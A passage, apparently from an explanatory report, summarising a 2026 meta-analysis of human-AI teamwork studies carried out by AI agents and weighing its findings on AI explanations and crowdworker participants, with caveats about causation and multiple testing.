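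An update covering only generative AI reached a different result on explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and analysed 420 papers with 1,955 results. The average effects were similar to those from 2024, at 0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better of people or AI alone. But this time, gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002) and smaller when the participants were crowdworkers (p < 0.001). If the finding about crowdworkers holds for matching, experiments with them may underestimate how much AI would help professionals.

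Neither finding shows cause and effect. Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments with each other, and those with explanations may also have had better models or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. The gains are measured against people working without AI, so they combine the benefit of the AI's answer with any benefit of the explanation. In the news-article experiment, every group saw the same affinity scores and only the highlights differed, so its results are narrower but give much clearer evidence about the effect of the highlights.
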